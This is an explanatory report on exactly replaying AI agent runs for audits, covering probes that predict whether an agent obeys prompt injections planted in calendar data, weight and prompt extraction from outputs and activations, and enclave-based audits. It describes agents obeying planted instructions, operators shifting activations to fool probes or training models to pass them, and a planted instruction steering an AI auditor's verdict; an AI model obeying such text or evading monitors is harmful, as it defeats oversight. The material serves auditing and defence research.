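*Causal Agent Replay* branches only between steps. With an exact replay, an auditor could also branch in the middle of a sentence or at a single layer, using the original random numbers. An unchanged replay would match the original bit for bit, so any difference after a change must come from that change. This control weakens once the texts diverge, because the same random numbers then select tokens from different probabilities. The recorded tool results may also no longer fit, since an agent on a new branch may ask for a file that the original never opened. Someone then has to simulate the tools, because an auditor can't issue real refunds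 to see what happens.

### Predicting whether an agent will obey a planted instruction

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested how much an auditor can learn from activations beyond what the text shows. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. In one case, a user asks when the next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction to send an email first. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, was run on 240 cases with a planted instruction and 40 without. It obeyed the instruction in 141 of the 240.

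Sinha captured activations at layer 20 of 28 at three points: after the agent read the outside material, before it chose a tool, and before it used the tool. A probe trained to separate harmful runs from all others flagged all 141 harmful runs before the harmful act. But it also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent did not obey the attack, and 18 of the 40 clean runs. The probe had mostly learned to detect whether the agent had seen an attack (exposure), not whether the agent was about to obey it (commitment).

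Sinha then trained monitors only on runs that contained an attack. The table gives the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The first column uses a simpler type of probe than the second.

| Monitor | Recognising an attack | Predicting that the agent will obey |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.853 |
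| Classifier using weighted words and word pairs from the prompt | 0.790 | 0.855 |
| Simpler word-based classifier | 0.908 | 0.793 |
| Classifier using NLA descriptions | 0.817 | 0.570 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.985 | 0.615 |

The best text classifier predicted obedience as well as the probe did. A stricter test used only user tasks that the monitors had not seen in training. The scores fell to 0.795 for the probe and 0.780 for the text classifier, still practically a tie. The results were similar on two other models of about the same size, except that the probe did better on Mistral-7B under the stricter test (0.856 against 0.806).

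For an auditor who has the full text, activations added little to this prediction. They were more useful for recognising an attack, and would matter most if the operator had removed or hidden parts of the text. The results come from small models on a single benchmark, with attackers who did not try to fool the probe.

The probe would also be a poor basis for accusations. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of the harmful runs, it also flagged 34 percent of the attacked runs in which the agent had not obeyed the attack. On four other styles of attack, it scored only 0.572, although a simpler probe still scored 0.756.

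The NLA descriptions were even less reliable as evidence. Some descriptions of the yoga runs mentioned trades and harvesting errors, which are not in the task or the planted instructions. Using three descriptions per activation instead of one raised the score for predicting obedience from 0.570 to 0.704, so part of the problem was chance variation between descriptions.

### Exact and reconstructed prompts

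Sinha labels each activation by its origin. An "exact prefix" activation comes from the same text the model had at that point in the run. A "normalized replay" activation comes from a prompt that software rebuilt from stored details of the case. Sinha warns that if the two prompts differ, an apparent signal may come from the reconstruction.

Early in the project, a related mistake inflated the monitors' scores. The prompts used to capture activations gave away the answer because they included both the tool call that the agent was about to make and information about the attack. Sinha found the error because every run had a manifest that recorded its settings and the source of its prompts.

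In a separate test on 200 cases, probes recognised attacks about equally well from exact prompts (1.000) and rebuilt ones (0.999). This is weak evidence that rebuilding prompts is safe, because the task was so easy that both scores were near the maximum, and the two kinds of activation came from different points in the run. A missing instruction or a wrong date could matter more when predicting a close decision, which is a harder task. An auditor with a full replay manifest doesn't have to rebuild the prompt, because the manifest contains the tokens.

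### When a close copy is enough

Even with the right tokens, rounding can change the activations. This hardly matters for many readings, because the replay follows the logged text and in most models the activations change only slightly. If rounding changes the vector *h* by a small amount *ε*, a probe's score changes by *w* · *ε*, so its result changes only if the score was already that close to the threshold. This fits Sinha's findings, in which using a different chip changed the probe's result in only two of the first 60 cases, both borderline.

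Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because rounding can change which experts the model uses. Branching is another, because rounding can decide which way the run goes if two tokens are almost tied at the point where the auditor lets the model continue. An exact replay gives the same continuation every time, but one continuation is poor evidence about the cause. If the last binary digit decides whether an agent deletes a file, the useful finding is that both outcomes were about equally likely, which the auditor learns by running many branches.

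Exactness matters more when the auditor doesn't trust the operator. Suppose the operator keeps the weights secret, runs the replay itself and gives the auditor the activations, and the auditor accepts small differences from the original run. Ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel, so in a vector of *d* numbers their combined effect on a probe's score grows roughly with √*d*. An operator that knows the probe can shift every number slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and the effect then grows with *d*. If the probe's weights are of similar size and the vector has 8,192 numbers, the deliberate shifts have about 90 times the effect of rounding. The operator can't make these shifts if the replayed vector must exactly match a hash of the original, recorded at the time of the run.

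### Evidence about causes

Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had already turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The July incident involved large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning, and the paper says, in a passage that Henry quotes, that most existing techniques struggle with these.

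Replay can establish what a model computed, but not why it acted. An operator could accept every recomputed number and still reject a claim that the model knew it was deceiving someone, because that claim depends on a probe or a translation of the activations, which has its own error rate. An auditor can strengthen the claim by showing that several methods agree and that changing the relevant activations changes the behaviour.

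Replay also comes too late to prevent the harmful action. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident, and replay mainly serves the last of these. In Sinha's experiment, a simple list of unsafe tools caught every harmful tool call once the agent had written it. An internal monitor's advantage was that it could warn up to two steps earlier, and a replay after the event is too late for that warning. Investigators can still train a probe on activations from a replayed incident, used as labelled examples, and the probe can then run while the model is in use.

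## What exact replay forces an operator to disclose

To replay a run without relying on the operator, an auditor needs the weights and the whole replay manifest. Operators keep most of this secret, but exact replay lets them withhold little of it. An auditor who lacks one layer's weights can't compute anything after that layer, and a missing line of the prompt makes the results wrong. In *ReplayAudit* the auditor receives the model, the checkpoints and the training data, which is acceptable because the client supplied the data and the base models are open. A company that sells access to a closed model has much more to lose from such disclosure.

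### The secrets and who suffers from a leak

| What the auditor needs | Who suffers if it leaks | Could a hash replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The operator, whose rivals get the model for nothing, and the public, if criminals run it without safeguards | No |
| Architecture | The operator, whose design rivals can copy | No |
| Kernels and other serving software | The operator, which loses a cost advantage, and vendors whose closed code it includes | No, but compiled programs can replace the source code |
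| Hidden instructions that the operator puts before the user's message | The operator and its business customers | No |
| The user's text and the results of tools | The user, and anyone whose details appear in the documents | No |
| Other users' text in the same batch | Those users | The auditor usually needs only the lengths, except perhaps for mixture-of-experts models |
| Batch sizes and hardware layout | The operator, because they reveal its traffic and costs | No |

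Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain why companies guard several of these. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and governments increasingly treat protecting the weights as a matter of national security. Architecture matters because better algorithms, by one estimate they cite, halve the computation needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, a stolen design loses much of its value within a few years, but private user data, such as a medical question, may stay sensitive for the user's whole life.

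Batching makes users' privacy harder to protect, because one forward pass can contain many people's conversations. *Sable* (2026) describes a system for proving that a model's exact computation was correct. Its proofs reveal parts of the computation, so a batch must contain only one client's requests unless the auditor is entitled to read everyone's.

### Hashes and encryption

Evaluators need to know that the version they tested is the one users get. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an arbitrary identifier for each version would be enough, and a hash of the weights can serve as that identifier without revealing anything about the model.

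But nobody can run a model from its hash. A layer with two weights, 2 and 1, given the input (3, 1), computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The hash of those weights is a string of digits with no arithmetical connection to 7, so it is useful only once the operator shows the weights. Ordinary encryption has the same limitation, because the encrypted weights look like random numbers and the key that makes them usable also reveals them.

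Some commitments, such as those in *TensorCommitments* (2026), let an auditor check that several hidden lists of numbers add up to another hidden list. This isn't enough for a language model, which multiplies hidden activations by hidden weights. To check a sampled value, the auditor in that system recomputes it with its own copy of the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs are designed to keep the weights hidden from the auditor, but not every proof of correct computation does this. *Sable* reveals parts of the weights with every proof, so a company that used it for a closed model would gradually publish the model.

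### Weights from output scores

An operator that withholds the weights and hands over only the numbers the model computes can still reveal parts of the model, as researchers have shown since 2024.

The weakness is in the model's final matrix multiplication, which turns a vector of *d* numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose *d* is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each prompt then produces 100,000 scores, but only 4,096 numbers determine them. Someone who collects the scores for many prompts can find *d* by counting how many lists of scores it takes before each new list is a weighted sum of the earlier ones, which here is 4,096. Further algebra recovers the matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the output.

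In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the company's ordinary interface for less than $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost under $2,000.

Most companies have since restricted their interfaces to return at most the probability of the token the model chose. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this still reveals a model's approximate dimensions. Its method, NightVision, uses strange prompts that make the model's next token very unpredictable, and samples each one until the same tokens have appeared under many prompts. It then counts dimensions much as before, and estimates the number of layers from response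 times. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23 percent on average and exactly right for four. For models above 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 percent. The attack is expensive because it takes more than 200 billion tokens, a tenth of OpenRouter's daily traffic.

Output scores reveal much less about the layers below the last one. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output, because no input used them. But attacks are improving. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) presents a method that recovers working equivalents of all the weights in one complete block from the block's outputs on chosen inputs. The attacker must know the architecture, and the block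 cannot represent word order. Commercial models have dozens of blocks and do represent word order, so the result is still far from stealing a whole model.

### Weights from activations

Activations are much more revealing than output scores. In the two-weight example, suppose an auditor sees that the input (3, 1) gives 7 and that the input (1, 2) gives 4. The weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> must then satisfy

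3*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> = 7
*w*<sub>1</sub> + 2*w*<sub>2</sub> = 4

and the only solution is 2 and 1. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) applies this to real models. It concerns systems that shuffle activations before showing them to another party. The attack first lines up the shuffled vectors, then solves for the weights of each linear layer. The recovered weights are in a different order from the originals but do the same job.

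The attacker needs about as many input vectors as each vector has numbers, and a single run supplies vectors for every layer. The widest matrices in Llama-3.1-70B take 28,672 numbers per token, so the complete activations of five average requests, at 6,000 tokens each, would supply enough equations for all of these matrices. Rounding and repetitive text would increase the number of requests needed, but an auditor who examined 3,200 runs a day would have far more than enough.

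This applies to an auditor who sees the inputs and outputs of each multiplication. An auditor who receives only one vector per token from layer 20, to use with a probe, learns far less. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by limiting how many layers and runs it discloses, or by running the auditor's probe itself and returning only the score.

### Text from activations

Activations also reveal what the user wrote. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost never produce the same final vector in a standard language model. The proof assumes smooth arithmetic without rounding, but they also found no two prompts with matching vectors in billions of comparisons on six real models.

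They also turned the result into a method for recovering a prompt from the activations at one layer:

1. Try tokens from the vocabulary as the first word, and compute the activations that each would produce.
2. Keep the one whose activations match the recorded vector.
3. With that token fixed, do the same for the second position, and continue to the end.

The search is fast because it settles one position at a time, but it requires the model's weights. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers a safety auditor who secretly keeps the activations. Without the weights, this auditor can run its own texts through the operator's system and train a second model to translate activations back into words. This attack scored 81.6 out of 100 for matching tokens on inputs of about 1,000 tokens. Another of the paper's attacks, which requires the weights, scored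 86.9 on a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens, working from activations in the middle of Llama-3-8B.

Dong and colleagues tested four defences, including coarser rounding and added noise, and none stopped the translation attack without badly damaging the model's usefulness. Noise is especially unsuited to exact replay, because the disclosed activations would no longer match the hash from the original run.

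The last layer can also reveal the prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, exactly recovered 97.5 percent of ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports exact recovery from a model's outputs alone only for inputs of up to 17 tokens.

An operator therefore can't protect a user by handing over activations instead of the conversation. It also can't hide its standing instructions by supplying their stored keys and values (the KV cache), since Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked KV cache as one way an attacker might get the data needed to recover the text. But hidden instructions are probably the least secure item on the list, so an operator gives up little by showing them to an auditor. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes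 how to recover them from token probabilities, and *PTP* (2026) cites tests in which simple questions extracted them from commercial models.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can establish about a past run | What the operator exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Almost nothing, since only new runs are available | The model's rough size, and perhaps its hidden instructions |
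| Tolerance checks on reported values | Whether the declared model probably produced the logged text | The weights and the text, but not every batch size |
| Activations on request | What the model computed, if the operator reports it honestly | The text, and the weights too if the auditor collects enough |
| Full weights and manifest | What the declared model computed, to the last bit | Everything |

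Tolerance checks still require the auditor to run the model, so they are less of a compromise between secrecy and proof than they appear. *VeriLLM* (2025) criticizes TOPLOC, one such check, for needing a trusted party to repeat the computation.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an example to show how access limits what an investigator can find. A financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can examine its own logs, prompts and documents, so it might find a planted instruction, but it can't see inside the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator, which has the least reason to hide the cause, sees only inputs and outputs and has to study a substitute model,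 which gives much weaker conclusions.

Exact replay would help the regulator only if the provider cooperated, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that no standard procedure for this exists.

### The dispute over access

Many researchers consider queries too weak for a serious audit. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare relying on them to doing biology without a microscope. A model may behave differently in each setting where people use it, and no set of test questions covers them all. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that queries have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. They also note that some outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

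In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of audit, with greater access allowing greater confidence. The lowest is a review that takes a few weeks, relies mostly on queries, and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The third gives auditors full access to the model's internals for several years, but a very sceptical party still couldn't rely on it in high-stakes situations. Only the fourth, which includes tamper-evident logs and inspection of the weights, is meant to withstand active deception. In January 2026 they judged the third level very difficult to achieve and the fourth infeasible. Exact replay would mainly help with these two levels.

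In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) regard the ability to query a model as the minimum access every auditor should have. Queries test the actual model without exposing its design, and the same test works on many systems. To decide what else an auditor needs, they treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the company complies with a rule, and works out what evidence would overturn it at an acceptable error rate. The auditor then gets the access needed to produce that evidence. By that standard, queries may be enough to test a general claim about bias, but a claim about what a model computed on a particular day last year needs replay, because new queries can't settle it.

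Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company could give evaluators one version of a system and users another. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and changed their behaviour. Random replays combined with network taps would expose a switch between versions. Cen and Alur also write that query results are sure to reflect how a system behaves in practice, which is too optimistic if the operator controls the system under test.

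The argument of Bucknall and colleagues, however, is that the auditor needs secrecy as well. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> what it requires from the evaluator, and let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub> be the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists if both overlaps contain something:

*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

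A replay requires the weights, which the operator wants to keep secret. The auditor may also want to keep its probes and its choice of runs secret. If the operator watches the auditor's work to make sure that nobody copies the model, it would learn which conversations the auditor suspects and what the probes look for. The operator could then train its next model to pass those probes. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that evaluations can't be fully trusted without privacy on both sides, and that most proposals protect only the company.

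Operators' fears about security are reasonable. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and every auditor with a copy of the weights is another target. An auditor that works for several companies could also carry knowledge from one to another, and export controls may stop foreign auditors from seeing some material. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage such risks with confidentiality agreements, work on company premises, and interfaces that never release the weights. This works when the auditor trusts the operator's computers. If the auditor doesn't trust them, keeping the weights there lets the operator control the replay while under investigation.

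### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The article is most specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. These entries are not enough to recompute a run. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

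The Act gives the European Commission a stronger power over general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. This access could support a replay if the necessary records existed, but the article doesn't require companies to keep them.

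The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock and colleagues criticise it for not saying what this means. They believe that the code's three standards correspond to queries only, partial access to internals and full access. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. These provisions concern tests of a model, not records of its past conversations.

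California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They can remove trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring replay, because developers had to record safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. But outsiders could repeat a test and get a similar score without reproducing any of the model's original activations.

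Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures without recomputing anything, so the audit requirement does not oblige developers to keep runs replayable, and neither do the other duties described here.

Other laws limit what auditors may see. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that the EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to protect confidential information. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires measures to be necessary and proportionate, so a government that wanted replayable records would have to justify keeping everyone's conversations for years to let auditors examine a few of them.

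## Replay inside sealed hardware and isolated facilities

An auditor can replay a run without taking the weights away. The two sides first agree on the few facts that may come out, and the operator then lets the auditor's program into a sealed machine that holds the weights and the log. The operator must trust the machine to leak nothing else, and the auditor must trust it to run the agreed program. Some existing systems rely on a special chip for both kinds of trust. Rival states are unlikely to trust the same chip, so Cankaya has designed a guarded room for them with computers from several suppliers.

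### How a chip proves what it runs

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so even the computer's administrator can't read it. The processor can also prove to a remote party which software the enclave loaded, a process called attestation. Gloria Z (2026) explains attestation in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

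As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hash with those of the earlier pieces. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the next piece of software and *m*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the value so far, the new value is

*m<sub>i</sub>* = H( *m*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, H(*s<sub>i</sub>*) )

The final value, called the measurement, changes if a single byte of the software changes. The chip uses a secret key, placed inside it by the manufacturer, to sign the measurement together with a random number from the auditor. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with that of the agreed software.

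The measurement must cover everything that affects the run. Gloria Z cites a review of WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service by the security company Trail of Bits, which identified incomplete measurements as a source of weaknesses. If software reads a setting that the measurement doesn't cover, someone can change the software's behaviour through that setting and the measurement will still look correct. In a replay, such a setting could select a different kernel or turn off the comparison with the logged hash.

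### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used attestation to let an operator and an auditor test a model together without trusting each other:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a secret key and a matching public key. The chip signs the public key along with the measurement.
2. The operator checks the signature and uploads the model, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
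3. The auditor does the same with a test program and test questions.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the enclave.
5. The test program produces one combined result, such as a score. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
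6. The enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log and shuts down.

The auditor can ask questions without seeing the weights or revealing the questions to the operator. A customer can later demand proof that an enclave is running the model whose hash is in the log.

The auditor would upload a replay program instead of a test, and the operator would supply the replay manifest along with the model. The signed result could be a yes or no on whether the recomputed activations match the hash from the original run, or could include a probe's score. AFTune already checks past fine-tuning in a similar way, though not bit for bit.

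Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

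The enclave reduced speed by only 10 percent but more than doubled the price, because it required renting a larger machine. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but their own prices show that this is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

They also had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits because memory was limited. In the enclave, the compressed model answered 51.4 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the 16-bit model on the GPU. Some of that gap may be chance, since the compressed model scored 52.6 and 48.6 percent in the two runs without an enclave. An enclave can do the compression itself and sign a statement that links the compressed model's hash to the full model's. This proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but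 replaying it can't reproduce a run of the full model, because compressed weights produce different activations.

An enclave without a GPU could still run an exact replay with Cankaya's emulator, but very slowly, since the prototype ran at only two tokens a second even without emulation.

### Enclaves with GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. Engineers have since removed that limit. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, June 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The model ran in an enclave across eight H200 GPUs, with software from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave.

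Confidential mode usually slows a model only slightly, because the GPU computes at full speed and only its encrypted communication with the main processor is slower. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that newer chips, which also encrypt the links between GPUs, run at nearly normal speed after tuning.

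Capturing activations increases the overhead of confidential mode. Servers normally launch the GPU operations for a token as one prepared sequence. The capture software must run its own code at each layer, so it turns this shortcut off, and the main processor then has to communicate with the GPU for every operation. With the shortcut off, confidential mode added 33 percent overhead on GLM-5.1 and 38 percent in another set of measurements.

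Those percentages leave out the slowdown from turning off the shortcut. In the second set of measurements, a job that took 0.445 seconds in ordinary serving took 1.567 seconds with capture and 2.168 seconds with capture and confidential mode, nearly five times as long. This delay hardly matters for replaying a few thousand runs. But for exact replay, an auditor would also have to confirm that the GPU uses the same kernels with the shortcut turned off. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the shortcut off only for the layers the auditor wants to see, which would also reduce the delay.

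Operators will want to control which activations leave the enclave, because anyone who collects enough of them can work out the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that passes on analytical signals but not raw weights, followed by a checkpoint that limits how much an auditor can extract. Pour Demain has demonstrated a similar layer of access controls.

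Evaluators have also audited a closed commercial model inside enclaves. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced "double-blind evaluations", which keep both the evaluator's questions and the company's weights secret. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts in GPU enclaves. The test shows that a large company will accept this arrangement for at least one of its lighter models. But the evaluators asked new questions rather than replaying past runs, and the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud.

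### Reliance on the chip's manufacturer

An auditor that relies on an enclave also relies on the company that made the chip. Anyone who obtains the manufacturer's signing keys can produce a valid report for software that no enclave ran. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of TEEs to accept, and doubts that states would rely only on manufacturers based in one country.

Researchers have also repeatedly found weaknesses in TEEs. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, while others infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws, but an auditor has to keep track of which versions are still safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that recent designs have favoured speed over resistance to physical attack.

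This is a particular problem if the enclave is in the operator's building. The operator already has the weights, so it would attack the enclave to forge a result or read the auditor's probes. If the enclave were in the auditor's building, the weights would be at risk instead.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being broken. The chance that an attacker can forge all three results is

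0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.001

but the chance that at least one of them leaks the model is

1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.271

Adding manufacturers therefore makes the result more trustworthy and the secrets less safe, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge.

An enclave also provides no proof of what the rest of the data centre is running. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second enclave on the same machine with a different model and no monitoring. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 1 percent of the capacity could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under four months. The strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) begins at that size.

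### The precedent of warhead inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict between proof and secrecy. An inspector wants to know whether a container holds a real warhead, but the radiation measurement that would confirm this also reveals details of the weapon's design. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which analyse the measurement and show the inspector only the conclusion.

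*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the working paper that contains Cankaya's design, cites two of these. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspector only "go" or "no go". TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum in an isolated environment.

These systems show that rivals can design an inspection whose result is a one-word answer. But Cankaya writes that researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One difficulty is that a saboteur can alter a chip during manufacture by changing only the chemical composition of some parts. This adds no circuitry for an inspector to find, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change.

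An AI audit is also harder than a warhead inspection. The information barrier in a warhead inspection performs one fixed analysis of a small measurement, while a replay has to run an entire language model. As auditors learn what to look for, they will want to change the programs that examine the results.

### Three clusters in a guarded room

In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own computers instead of a shared chip, and the only parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones. One of these is a splitter, which copies a light signal through fused glass fibres, so an inspector can check it with a microscope.

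The replay takes place in a guarded room in the operator's data centre. The room holds at least three small clusters of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the auditor trusts and one that a third party trusts. The clusters use different hardware and software, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Monitored optical links are their only connections to anything else. An audit proceeds as follows:

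1. The auditor picks random hashes from the record made by the network taps and sends its choice into the room through a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the data behind those hashes, along with the manifest and the weights. Splitters deliver the same data to every cluster.
3. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and replays the run.
4. Each cluster screens the run for violations, for example by checking whether the model is on an approved list.
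5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If the verdicts agree, the room releases a short message, which by default contains only the hashes that passed. If a run broke a rule, the message can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.
6. The operator's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, and can send it in batches or at random times. This removes anything hidden in the timing or the form of the light. A splitter returns a copy to the auditor's cluster, which checks that the operator forwarded the message unchanged.

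Exact replay matters in this room because the clusters have different hardware. Normally they would round differently, and the resulting differences would be hard to tell from sabotage. If every cluster reproduces the original GPU's rounding, their results should match in every bit.

A computer simple enough to secure is too slow to run a large model. Cankaya therefore gives each party a small, secure computer that controls fast commercial GPUs. The small computer sends the GPUs the inputs of the run but withholds the result that the operator claimed, then compares the GPUs' output with that result itself. A tampered GPU can't fake a match without access to the claimed result. This protection would fail if the operator could hide the claimed result among the inputs. Fixing the weights and the format of the manifest before the run would give the operator fewer ways to do this.

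Some rules, such as a ban on using a model for fraud, take judgement to check. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private files inside a TEE and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer carries at most two bits. The operator could plant an instruction in the files that tells the auditor to answer "true". The instruction would remain in the signed transcript, but that helps only if someone reads it. Cankaya would run similar AI inspectors in the guarded room, without relying on a TEE, and leaves open whether such tricks would work on them.

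### Auditor-trusted and operator-trusted hardware

An auditor learns far more if the replay runs on hardware it trusts. The auditor's cluster can read the weights, kernels and conversation, confirm exactly which program ran, and apply probes to the activations. But hardware the auditor controls might also secretly send this material out.

If only the operator's hardware runs the replay, the auditor has no machine inside that could leak anything. The auditor can limit the size of the inputs and outputs and the amount of computation between them, and it sees hashes of both. But it can't read the program, so it can't tell directly whether a replayed task was a chatbot's answer or part of a training run.

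Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a way to rule out large training runs under these conditions. They call a data centre's work compartmentalized if it divides into small, separate tasks. If task *i* turns the input *x<sub>i</sub>* into the output *y<sub>i</sub>*, then each task must satisfy

size(*x<sub>i</sub>*) ≤ *a*, size(*y<sub>i</sub>*) ≤ *b*, computation(*i*) ≤ *c*

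where *a*, *b* and *c* are limits that the parties set. The operator must be able to recompute each output from that task's input and a fixed copy of the weights and code, with nothing carried over from other tasks.

Answering users fits easily within these limits, because a request of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes and the weights don't change between requests. Training exceeds them, because each step needs the state left by the previous one. For a model with a trillion weights, that state is about eight million times the size of the million-token request. The fixed copy doesn't contain the new state, so the operator would have to bring it in as input and break the size limit. The operator could try to divide the training into many tiny tasks, but Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre couldn't pass their checks during a frontier training run, even with training methods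 designed to evade them.

The recomputation should be exact, because the operator could otherwise hide training updates in the tolerated differences and pass them from one task to another.

Compartmentalization suits a treaty that limits training, but it doesn't help an auditor investigate a particular conversation. A request for instructions to make a pathogen can be the same size and need the same amount of computation as a request for a cake recipe. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a machine that can read the text and whose reports the auditor can trust.

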